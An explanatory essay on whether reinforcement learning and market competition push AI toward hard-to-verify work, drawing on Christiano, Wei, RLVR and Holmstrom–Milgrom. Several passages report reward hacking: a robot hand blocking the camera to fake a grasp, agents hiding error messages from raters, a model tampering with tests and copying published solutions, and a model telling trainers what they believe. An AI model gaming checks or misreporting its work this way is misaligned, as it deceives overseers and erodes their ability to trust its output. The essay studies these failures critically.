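# Whether Training and Market Incentives Push AI into Work That Cannot Be Verified

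## What makes AI work hard to verify, and what is the dispute about?

AI systems do many kinds of work, from writing computer programs to giving business advice, and some of it is harder to check than the rest. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but nobody can check advice on strategy that way. Some AI safety researchers argue that training methods and customer demand both draw AI towards work that is hard to check, where it may learn to look successful without being so. The worry goes back at least to 2019, when AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* contrasted goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, with goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out what is true. The opposing argument is that developers choose what to train for and users choose what to delegate, so people can keep AI to work they can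 check.

### Checkability is a matter of degree

A task is checkable if someone can reliably judge the result and the time, money, expertise and delay involved are small compared with the value of the work. It is hard to check if judging the result takes a lot of time, money or expertise, if experts dispute the verdict, or if no current method can settle it. A specialist with good tools may therefore easily check work that the person who ordered it cannot check at all.

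*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how hard various tasks are to do and to check. A sudoku takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem becomes trivial to check with an answer key, and a program becomes much easier to check with tests that cover enough cases. The work of producing the key or the tests should count as part of the effort of verification.

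Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring what AI can do, separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where it is hard to confirm that the goal was met. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens the usual split between easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the hard tasks are of many kinds. One reader of that essay commented that AI will probably take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others. That seems right, since a firm can pay for more checking. Money helps less with the hardest tasks to check, which Ryan Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) as tasks where human experts often disagree, automatic tests don't help, and checking the work may be hardly easier than doing it.

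### A sorting function and a memo

Suppose a firm asks an AI system for a sorting function, a short program that puts any list into order. The firm also asks for a memo advising whether to enter a new market.

A programmer can judge most of the sorting function right away without understanding how it works. She runs it on a few thousand lists and has the computer confirm that each result is in order and contains the same items as the original list.

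Some faults surface only long after the work has been checked. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The bug went unnoticed for about two decades, even though the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it in a well-known textbook. It appears only on lists of roughly a billion items, when the sum of two positions is too large for the space allotted to it. The same bug affects mergesort, a common sorting method.

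TimSort, the default sorting method in Java, Python and Android, was already running on billions of devices when de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to prove it correct and found that it could crash. Their proof of a repaired version took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them manual. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where they worked, an earlier repair had been wrong.

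Some doubt may always remain about even a sorting function, because it usually can't be tested on every input. But the doubt concerns rare cases, and anyone who cares enough can reduce it with more work.

The memo is much harder to verify. A manager can see at once whether it is clear, whether the arithmetic adds up and whether the reports it cites exist. An expert on the market might also notice that it overlooks a licensing rule, though a second expert might weigh that rule differently. If the firm enters the market, the sales figures arrive a year or two later, and they reflect the sales team, the economy and luck as well as the advice, so a good memo can be followed by a loss. The programmer can run her function a million times, but the firm makes this decision only once and never sees the result of the option it rejected. If it follows advice to stay out, it gets no sales figures from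 the new market, and if it enters, it never learns how it would have done at home.

*How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes the worst outcome with a business plan as "persuasive and full of holes". Faults matter most when they are both hard to see and expensive. The column notes that buyers have long had this trouble with builders and used cars, and that bad sellers often do well in such markets because good ones struggle to prove that they are good. Reviews, trusted brands and the threat of a lawsuit partly help. The problem predates AI, but AI can produce plausible work far faster than people can check it.

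### How training by reward works

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes one or more attempts at a task, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Over many rounds, the model moves towards whatever earns the highest average reward from that grader. Developers commonly use three kinds of grader.

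People can grade an AI's work during training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The robot learned to flip from about 900 judgements, which took the person less than an hour, while it practised for about 70 simulated hours. The method is attractive because it needs so little human time, but this also means that the robot's reward for most of its practice depended on a prediction of what a person would like.

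An automatic check can do it instead. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits the sorting function well, because the reward can be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Good checks take work to build. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes how its developers started with 4.87 million proposed changes to public software projects and ended with 265,617 programming tasks whose tests worked reliably enough to train on.

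For the memo there are no tests to run. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, sum up the difficulty with open-ended work: no ground truth is available, human marking is expensive, and programs that predict human approval are easy to game. Many developers therefore use a rubric reward, in which a judging model marks the answer against a written list of criteria. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the usual formula:

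reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for the memo has four criteria. The memo earns 5 points for estimating the size of the market from a named source, 4 for discussing the cost of pulling out and 3 for naming the main competitors, and it loses 4 for including any important figure without a source. A memo that does all four things scores (5 + 4 + 3 − 4) / 12, or about 0.67. The score rises to 1 if the model deletes the unsourced figure, but it also rises to 1 if the model invents a source for the figure and the judge cannot look sources up.

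The trained model depends on the judge as well as the rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers kept the rubric fixed, changed the judging model, and found that the trained model came out differently. But a better judge does not always produce a better model. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions and found that cheap judges often did nearly as well as expensive ones. On one set of medical tasks, grading cost 45 cents per thousand with the cheap judge they favoured and $133.20 with a leading model. These results show that grading can be cheap, but they are weaker evidence that verification can be, because other AI models also scored the trained models, and Plesner and colleagues caution that agreement between judges does not establish that a verdict is true.

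Developers can combine all three sources, as Microsoft AI did. Its programming tasks relied mainly on tests. For general helpfulness, it mixed predicted human preferences, AI judges working mostly from rubrics, and automatic checks of simple requirements, such as keeping a reply to one paragraph.

### A reward reaches only what the grader observes

The measure that earns the reward is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the developer wants. Passing tests is a proxy for sorting correctly, and a rubric score is a proxy for sound advice. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people, or in this case training programs, optimize heavily for it.

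The model need not intend any of this. The grader sees an observation (a video clip, a test result, a finished memo), and training strengthens whatever produced observations that scored well. A good outcome is usually, but not always, the easiest way to produce a good observation. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped the human judges see depth.

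*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that when human raters see only part of what happened, training can reward an AI for hiding failures or for wasteful displays of success. In one deliberately simple example, an agent running commands on a computer can discard its error messages. If the raters think such hiding is unlikely enough, they take the absence of error messages as a sign of success, and training favours the agent that hides its failures. In another, the agent learns to print a long log that the raters would rather not read, because they underrate its work without it.

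*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Roughly, if a model could behave in any way at all and a proxy differs from the true goal, then some change in behavior would raise the proxy score and lower the goal score, unless one of the two gives every behavior the same score. The theorem implies that an exploit exists, but not that training will find it or that it would do much damage.

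Models can also cheat on checkable tasks. Microsoft AI caught its model looking up published solutions online, searching a project's stored history for the answer and tampering with the tests. But the developers could see what had happened and fix much of it by cutting network access, removing later history and restoring the test files before grading. They also found automatic checks less prone to hacking than other rewards. A programmer who suspects the sorting function can always test it on new lists, but she has no such test for the memo, and a gap between the rubric and sound advice could last for years before anyone noticed it. Adding criteria narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the model still learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, whatever the rubric was meant to achieve.

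A proxy can still be very useful. Real sources and a section on competitors improve most memos, so a model that learns to include them has learned something useful. How far and how soon the proxy diverges from the goal is an empirical question.

### Four links, and a choice at each

The claim that training and markets push AI into work nobody can verify is a chain of four claims:

1. Firms and individuals want hard-to-check work done and will pay AI companies for it.
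2. Developers train models for that work with proxies, because they have no direct measure of quality.
3. Users delegate the work, which is to say they hand its execution to AI, and do not adequately check what comes back.
4. Restricting AI to checkable tasks costs too much to last while competitors do without the restriction.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Demand for memos might be enormous and developers might still find a training signal that tracks good advice. The signal might be poor and managers might read every memo with an expert at their side. Managers might be careless, and insurers or regulators might make carelessness expensive enough that firms keep AI away from such decisions. Someone who gives each link four chances in five, taking the earlier ones as given, should believe the whole chain at only about 41 per cent. (The figure is only an illustration.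 Each link can also hold in part, and half a chain could still do some harm.)

The reply to the argument is that every step depends on a human choice. People choose the tasks used in reinforcement learning. When Microsoft AI assembled science and mathematics questions for training, it dropped the open-ended ones that had no checkable answer, and nothing forced it to keep them. The manager can ask AI for market data, check it, and write the recommendation herself. If people can refuse at each step, then "push" is the wrong word, and the outcome depends on what they decide.

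Those who make the argument can accept all this and still ask what people lose by refusing. Because users want helpful replies, the same company also trained its model to be helpful in conversation, using predicted preferences and AI judges even though it could not fully check the results. A manager whose rivals get their memos in ten minutes may feel that she has no real choice. Christiano's later idea of inaccessible information, things a model may know that people have no way to confirm, suggests that people could lose more by refusing as models improve. The main disagreement is over whether they would lose enough that most would eventually give in, and showing that they have a choice doesn't settle it.

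People on both sides also tend to confuse the claim that AI becomes more competent at hard-to-check work with the claim that more AI effort goes into it. Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, is about competence. It suggests that AI will be best at tasks like the sorting function, but it doesn't predict how many memos firms will order. A firm could commission a thousand memos a week from a model that is mediocre at strategy, particularly if the memos read well, so rising sales of AI advice are no evidence that the advice is good. A model could also become an excellent strategist that few firms trust enough to use, so a rising score on a test of business advice is no evidence that firms are delegating more of it.

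## Why might competition push AI beyond what people can check?

Between 2018 and 2021, Paul Christiano made much of the early case for the fourth link, the claim that restricting AI to checkable tasks is too uncompetitive to last. He made it in parts, two of which seem at first to contradict each other.

### The particle accelerator

In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse it because they don't understand it and give up a large range of useful things the AI could do. Christiano expected such cases long before AI matched human ability overall, because a system can far surpass people in one field while lagging behind them in others.

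The same choice comes up in training. A developer can reward results, such as a working accelerator or a profitable company, however the AI reached them, or reward only decisions that people understand. Christiano thought that rewarding results alone was dangerous. Rewarding only decisions that people understand is safer, but it rules out the accelerator.

The accelerator is a fairly easy case, since physicists can eventually tell whether the machine does what they wanted. Christiano also said that refusing would permanently rule out these options, which seems too strong. Physicists who turn the design down today might work out the argument in five years, or find another way to test it. They would certainly lose time, and how much that matters depends on who else is building accelerators.

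Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could stay on her own land and take things slowly. But whoever develops technology fastest tends to get a larger share of the resources that nobody yet owns, so cautious people lose ground even if nobody attacks them. He added that even without competition, people would still want nicer things next year and would use AI early to get them, and he guessed that the problem might then be about a third as large. This rough guess suggests that a truce between companies or countries would leave some of the pressure in place.

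Christiano also argued that competition would keep developers from limiting AI to tasks with a clear definition of success. He expected AI to improve gradually, so the leading developer would have rivals with systems almost as good and would have to make AI safe for whatever people wanted done. A developer with a huge lead could be more selective. Christiano put the chance that the first developer of powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage at perhaps one in four, and said that others might put it at two in three, so this part of the argument rests on a forecast that he knew many people disputed.

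He did not think any of this made the outcome inevitable. People could agree to hold back, or researchers could find a way to make AI both safe and competitive. He thought how people behave was the largest source of uncertainty after the difficulty of the technical problem.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning will help much more with persuading Bob to vote for Alice than with helping him figure out whether he should. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, but trial and error is little use without a quick result that shows which ones succeeded. A campaigner who wants Bob's vote can try many messages on people like him, see which ones work and send more of those. If she wants to help him work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows that she has succeeded. Christiano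 draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live a good life, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

People will naturally use a goal they can measure as a proxy for one they can't. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first, the best way to do this may well be to prevent crime. As the AI searches more widely, it finds other ways, such as hiding the force's failures, discouraging complaints and creating a false sense of security. Similarly, profit now roughly tracks the value that companies deliver to consumers, but Christiano thinks companies will eventually make most of their profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. When investors try to do some good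 with the proceeds, he expects their advisers to manipulate them into believing they succeeded.

People will notice the early failures and respond by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses, which Christiano grants will work for a while. He then predicts that fixing the measures will become too complicated for human reasoning and will itself depend on trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. His argument depends heavily on this prediction, but he doesn't say when this will happen or how anyone would know. If AI also helps people find the faults in their measures, they might be able to keep fixing them.

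In his story there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether the situation is good. Some countries try to stop, but he says they rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. He states this fourth link in a single sentence and offers no evidence for it beyond the general logic of competition.

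Christiano later gave another reason why stopping would be hard. When Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), asked him why people couldn't take back the work they had delegated to AI, Christiano asked what they would delegate it to instead. A firm that has let its analysts go can't go back to relying on their memos the next week. This suggests that restricting AI gets harder over time, and that a firm that wants to be able to take work back from AI should keep some of its analysts.

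The argument doesn't depend on any particular view of what goes on inside an AI. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had read it as a warning about narrow systems without goals of their own. Christiano replied, in a comment on Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), that he had made no such claim. He was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured objectives used in training or unrelated values picked up along the way, and thought it didn't matter much. That seems right for delegation, because a manager who can't tell good strategy from bad is in trouble in either case.

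### Knowledge that people can't get at

In 2020 Christiano shifted his focus from goals to inaccessible information, which a model may learn because it helps with prediction. He defined it by first describing two ways information can be accessible.

People can directly check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next by listening to her, but they can't check a claim about what she is thinking in the same way. Some answers that people can't check directly are accessible by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets these right. A model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict next year, perhaps because it has learned an accurate simulation of the world. Christiano called such transfer dicey and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

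People can use what they learn by either route to check something new. Information is accessible if they can reach it in any number of such steps. Whether a machine will break tomorrow is accessible, for example, but hidden damage in one of its parts may not be.

Suppose developers try to train a model to tell them what it knows, such as whether Alice is happy. They penalize wrong answers to questions they can check, and implausible or inconsistent answers to the rest. They hope the model will learn to put its picture of Alice's mind into words, but it could instead learn to work out which answer the trainer will like best. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. For each question x, it gives the answer y with the smallest penalty, L(x, y).

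Suppose a trainer asks 100 questions and is right about the answers to 95 of them. A perfectly honest model agrees with the trainer 95 times. A model that follows the "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answer the trainer believes agrees 100 times, so training favours it. If the trainer is right about all 100, the two models score the same. Christiano feared that training might favour the instrumental policy even then, because it may be simpler. It only has to replace the question asked with "What does the trainer believe?", while an honest model needs an extra mechanism to translate what it knows into words.

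Christiano himself raised two reasons to doubt that this will happen. A weak model may not understand its trainer well enough to guess what the trainer wants to hear. The instrumental policy also takes more computation, because the model has to work out what is true and then decide what to say. He saw no clear way to exploit this difference in computation without making models less competitive, but he called his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a way around it.

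The model may also lack the knowledge in the first place. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) imagined a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. Flint presumed that the model had in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics. One commenter objected that people had predicted the positions of the stars since ancient times without those laws. The objection seems fair, because accurate predictions show that a model has learned something useful, but not necessarily the explanation that people want from it.

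### A company run on A/B tests

Even if models do have inaccessible knowledge, it may be no more than a missed opportunity. Christiano thought that it would become a safety problem under three conditions:

1. People care about inaccessible facts.
2. Those who can't use such facts lose out to those who can.
3. Some AI systems can use them to gain influence.

The first condition is easy to accept. People want their friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for smiling faces on a camera.

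For the second, Christiano asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B tests of things it can easily measure. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions to two randomly chosen groups and keeps the one that scores better. Suppose an online shop tests sending its customers a second daily email, and sales that week go up by 2 per cent. It adopts the second email, then tests a third. Some customers are getting annoyed, but they won't leave until the spring, long after the test ends. The shop also tests whether its programmers should spend Fridays tidying up old code. They release more features without the tidying, so the shop stops it. The tests never favour research, because its benefits take years to appear.

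All of these tests can be accurate while the company falls apart. Christiano thought that such a company would use up every resource it couldn't measure, including maintainable code, customers' goodwill, research, its ability to hire and its standing with regulators. Rivals could also offer it deals with a visible gain and a hidden loss. He worried that people who use AI only for what they can check would do about as badly against competitors whose AI considers everything relevant. He expected inaccessible information to matter even more in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and finance.

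The example is more convincing about A/B tests than about AI. Ordinary companies avoid this problem by relying on the judgement of experienced people, which other people can partly check. A second programmer can read the code and say whether it is a mess. So the example shows that a company needs judgement about things it can't easily measure, but not that this judgement must be beyond human checking. To reach that conclusion, Christiano has to assume that AI will become so much better at judging such things that companies relying on people can't keep up. He presented this as a worry and an aid to intuition, which seems the right amount of confidence.

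The third condition involves an idea he had named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The hope is that whenever an AI could follow some plan to gain influence for an arbitrary purpose, people could have their own AI follow a matching plan that serves what they want in the long term and leaves them no worse off in the competition. If so, safe AI could compete with dangerous AI. But people also have to recognize the matching plan. Suppose an AI offers its owners ten plans, and they can tell which one will make the most money but not which ones will leave them in control of it. They can choose well if they want only money, but they have to guess if they also want to stay in control.

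Christiano argued that people need to know how well things are really going to pursue human flourishing, whereas an AI can become dangerous by pursuing almost any long-term goal, since gaining influence helps with most of them. For example, a model that learned to raise its total reward over 50 minutes might go on to pursue its total reward over 50 years. He left open whether anyone would want to build such a system or might build one by accident.

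### Measurable goals and uncheckable means

Two of Christiano's arguments seem to conflict. In 2019 he argued that powerful optimization would favour goals that are easy to measure. A year later he argued that a company that sticks to what it can measure will fail. If such companies fail, it is not obvious why AI that pursues measurable goals would become widespread.

Both can be true if the goal is measurable while the means and side effects are not. The firm considering a new market might want the highest possible profit over three years, which its accountants can measure. Its AI recommends a plan that depends on a supplier going bankrupt and a regulator losing interest. The AI may have good reasons to expect both, but nobody at the firm can check those reasons. The plan also uses up the goodwill of existing customers, which nobody measures. The A/B company fails because it insists on measuring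 every step and looks only a week ahead. This firm can beat it while still pursuing an easily measured goal, because it measures the final result and leaves the steps to the AI.

A weakness of this explanation is that training an AI on three-year profits means waiting three years for each score. The AI would probably have to learn from shorter tasks and apply the lessons to longer ones, and Christiano was unsure about this kind of transfer. If the transfer works badly, AI will be poor at long-term strategy, and firms that limit AI to steps people can check will be at less of a disadvantage.

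Christiano gives a good reason to expect AI to use methods that nobody can check to get results that everyone can see, such as a trading strategy that makes money for reasons nobody understands. He gives much less reason to expect AI to do good work when the result is also hard to measure, such as advice on how to live well, because he expects AI to pursue proxies instead. The memo about the new market falls between these cases, because profit is a late and rough measure of its quality.

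### Three objections from 2019

In December 2019 a critic writing as grue_slinky raised three objections to the first part of Christiano's story. One used a historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems, and tried it on his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. In grue_slinky's view, people usually treat a new method as Dantzig did, trying it on everything, soon noticing where it fails, and doing little harm along the way.

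If that pattern holds for AI, the third link fails, because users do check what they get. One reader answered that Dantzig could ignore his algorithm's recommendations, while an AI with some autonomy can act before anyone notices a mistake, and its mistakes may be subtler. Dantzig was also lucky that his diet was so absurd. If the algorithm had recommended a pleasant diet that slowly damaged his heart, he might have followed it for twenty years. His story suggests that users catch obvious failures, but it is weak evidence that they would catch the flaws in a business plan that reads well. Another reply was that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, which has no real precedent.

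grue_slinky next objected that machine learning was already in wide use with no sign of the trouble that Christiano predicted. This counts against the second and third links together, since it suggests that either the proxies were good enough or people were catching the failures. Readers replied by pointing to worries about biased algorithms, whose fairness is hard to measure, and to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. More direct evidence has since come from Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, who blamed the misalignment he saw in AI models in 2026 mainly on poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

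These replies are hard to reconcile with the one about 90 per cent of the economy. If the argument applies only when AI runs almost everything, then problems with today's AI are weak evidence for it, just as the lack of problems in 2019 was weak evidence against it. It seems better to say that failures should appear gradually, and accept that their absence would count against the argument.

Finally, grue_slinky asked why anyone should single out measurement. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has other weaknesses. It needs a lot of data, and annual figures for a country's economic output supply a few hundred data points at most. AI might therefore advance much faster in microeconomics than in macroeconomics, which could also have bad effects. This is an objection to the second link, which treats the lack of a direct measure as the main obstacle to training. A defender of Christiano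 replied that deep learning would probably overcome its other weaknesses in time, and that learning to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was most likely to go wrong. That reply is a prediction, and the defender thought AI would probably learn to do what people mean too. In practice, scarce data and the lack of a direct measure are often hard to separate, and the firm's one-off decision about the new market involves both.

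People who accepted the scenario disagreed about how bad it would be. One thought everyone alive might lead a great life while humanity lost its influence over the long-term future. About six others, all interested in AI safety, expected daily life to get worse. Christiano thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms while reducing their share of influence. If he is right, the fourth link is stronger, because people whose lives are improving have little reason to demand a halt.

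Ben Pace, who summarized the discussion in 2020, compared giving up AI at that stage to living like the Amish, only more extreme, and noted that most people never consider doing so. The Amish show that a group can turn down technology its neighbours use, but they can do this because they live in a country that protects them and their property. A firm that turned down AI advice would have no such protection against its competitors, and a country might have none against its enemies.

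### Designing AI instead of searching for it

Flint's reply to Christiano challenges the second link in a different way. Machine learning is in effect a search through a huge range of possible programs for one that scores well. Flint pointed out that this would be an odd way to run a chopstick factory, with one room turning out sticks of random shapes and people in another room scoring each one. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves from principles they understand, so they have reasons beyond a good score to trust these machines. Flint accepted Christiano's argument as a strong case against relying on search, and concluded that AI developers should consider design. If they could design an honest model, they wouldn't need to train one with proxies.

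Christiano agreed that design had worked well in other fields, but said that search was working far better in AI. He was more hopeful about design in the future, when AI systems might do it. Another commenter summed up the history of AI by saying that very smart people tried for a long time to do without search and got poor results until they began using it on a very large scale. Search's advantage may be smaller in some cases. A third commenter noted that the game-playing program MuZero, which relies more on search than AlphaZero, did only somewhat better.

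Design might not solve the problem. One reader imagined a carefully designed AI that reads a book. Its designers didn't hand-code what it learns from the book and may not understand the result. Another reader, who worked on an AI architecture with a hand-written learning algorithm, said inaccessible information was still a very hard problem for that architecture. Flint agreed that a designed AI would probably still use search once it was running, and argued only that design should play a part in building the basic system.

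Christiano's answer to Flint makes the second link depend partly on the fourth. Developers can avoid training with proxies, but for now they would have to accept much weaker AI. If someone found a way to design AI that could compete, both links would be in doubt.

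## Does training make AI better mainly at work that can be checked?

Christiano expected developers to train AI for hard-to-check work with proxies, because they have nothing better. But one of the most successful recent training methods works best on tasks that hardly need a proxy, such as mathematics problems with known answers. If AI improves fastest at those tasks, training may push it towards checkable work, which would help anyone who wants to keep it there.

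### How a model learns from an automatic check

That method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), can use automatic checks other than code tests. As Kyars explains in *What is RLVR?*, the score can also come from a task's outcome or from formal validation, as when a computer checks a proof.

Take a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The model writes eight solutions, and two of them end in 42. A program compares each final answer with the answer key:

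reward = 1 if the final answer matches the key, and 0 if it doesn't

The average reward is 0.25, so in one common version of the method, each correct solution counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. The training program then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the two correct ones and less likely to write solutions like the other six, and moves on to the next problem.

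The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches 42 through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. Over thousands of problems, training should still favor sound methods, because they reach the right answer much more often. The problems also need to be suitably difficult. If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them.

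A quick check lets developers repeat this many times. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 competition problems, going through the set 15 times. A simple program marked about 61,000 answers in a run that took 2.6 hours on one machine. A manager who spent ten minutes on each of 61,000 memos would need more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

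*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) attributes the method's success to feedback that is unbiased, unlimited and almost free. The lack of bias may matter most. Suppose a judge passes 70 per cent of good memos and 30 per cent of bad ones, and each pass earns a reward of 1. Writing a good memo instead of a bad one then raises the expected reward by 0.4, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. If the judge's errors are random, the model can still learn to write good memos, but it needs more attempts. But if the judge always favours long memos, more attempts only make the model better at writing long ones.

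### What makes a task easy to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei spells out his "verifier's law" with five properties that make a task easier to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

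The sorting function has all five. It can only pass or fail a single test, but different attempts at it can be ranked by the share of tests they pass. The memo on entering a new market does badly on almost all of them, though a firm could have several managers read different memos at once.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This makes the evidence partly circular, because if AI had progressed equally fast in business strategy, the popular benchmarks would not have shown it.

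In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. He compares AI, which now automates work that people can verify, with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that people could spell out as rules, such as bookkeeping. For work that can't be verified, he thinks developers have to rely on imitation, which is weaker, or hope that skills carry over from other tasks. In April 2026, he saw this pattern in the latest models, which had improved more at programming and mathematics than at writing or consulting, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

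The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that being able to check the result of a task isn't enough for AI to improve quickly at it. His example is computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary websites and programs as a person would. Anyone can check whether an AI ordered the right item, yet he thought progress had been surprisingly slow. A developer can give a thousand AI agents identical copies of a programming problem, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A task must therefore also be what he calls "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel in a simulation that behaves the same way every time. Running a business or winning a court case is far from grindable, because each attempt takes months or years in the real world and nobody can rerun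 it with one decision changed to find out what worked.

Patel also expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build good copies of websites and programs for practice. Developers have since begun to build practice tasks automatically. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system in which every task has a starting state, an example of a finished state and a program that checks the result. The check must give 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one, but a check can meet that requirement and still accept wrong results. If the task is to order a blue mug, for example, a check for any order would also accept a red mug. A separate stage therefore tests whether each check matches the instruction, and repairs it if necessary. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported scores of about 73 per cent for both models on OSWorld 2, a test of computer use.

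So a developer can sometimes make a task repeatable by building a copy of the place where it happens. This is fairly easy for a checkout page but not for the market in the firm's memo, with its customers, competitors and regulators. Progress on computer use therefore gives little reason to expect similar progress on market strategy.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied a related problem long before RLVR. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Standardized tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers paid this way would have more reason to teach basic skills and would give up potential pay when they spent time on curiosity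 instead.

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week. On a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours teaching basic skills and 20 encouraging curiosity. For each dollar of bonus she is offered per hour of teaching basic skills, she moves two hours from curiosity to basic skills. Pupils need both, so suppose the value of her work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

| Bonus per hour | Hours on basic skills | Hours on curiosity | Value of her work |
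|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $5 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The $5 bonus might also persuade her to work four extra hours on basic skills. The value would then be 34 × 10, or 340, which is still less than the school got with no bonus. Test scores would go up in every case, so a school that looked only at scores would think the bonus was working.

If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

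best bonus = value of an extra hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours lost from it)

In the example, when the teacher divides her time evenly, an extra hour on basic skills is worth about 20, but it replaces an hour on curiosity that is also worth about 20. The best bonus is therefore zero. This result depends on the assumption that people do some useful work without a bonus, because they enjoy it up to a point.

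Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed that an employer with two workers give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. The first worker then has no hard-to-measure duties to neglect. The firm could do something similar by having AI collect the market data and do the arithmetic while a manager on a fixed salary writes the recommendation.

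This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom give factory work paid by the piece as an example where they might not be, because a worker can always go faster by taking less care. The memo may have the same problem, because choosing which data to collect already takes some judgement about what matters.

### A model has no fixed stock of effort

A teacher who spends an hour on basic skills has one less hour for everything else, but a developer can train a model longer on mathematics without training it any less on writing. Practice at one task can also make the model better at another. In the formula, if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the "hours lost" become negative and the best bonus goes up. Strong rewards for checkable work could therefore harm, help or have no effect on an AI's other work, depending on how well skills carry over.

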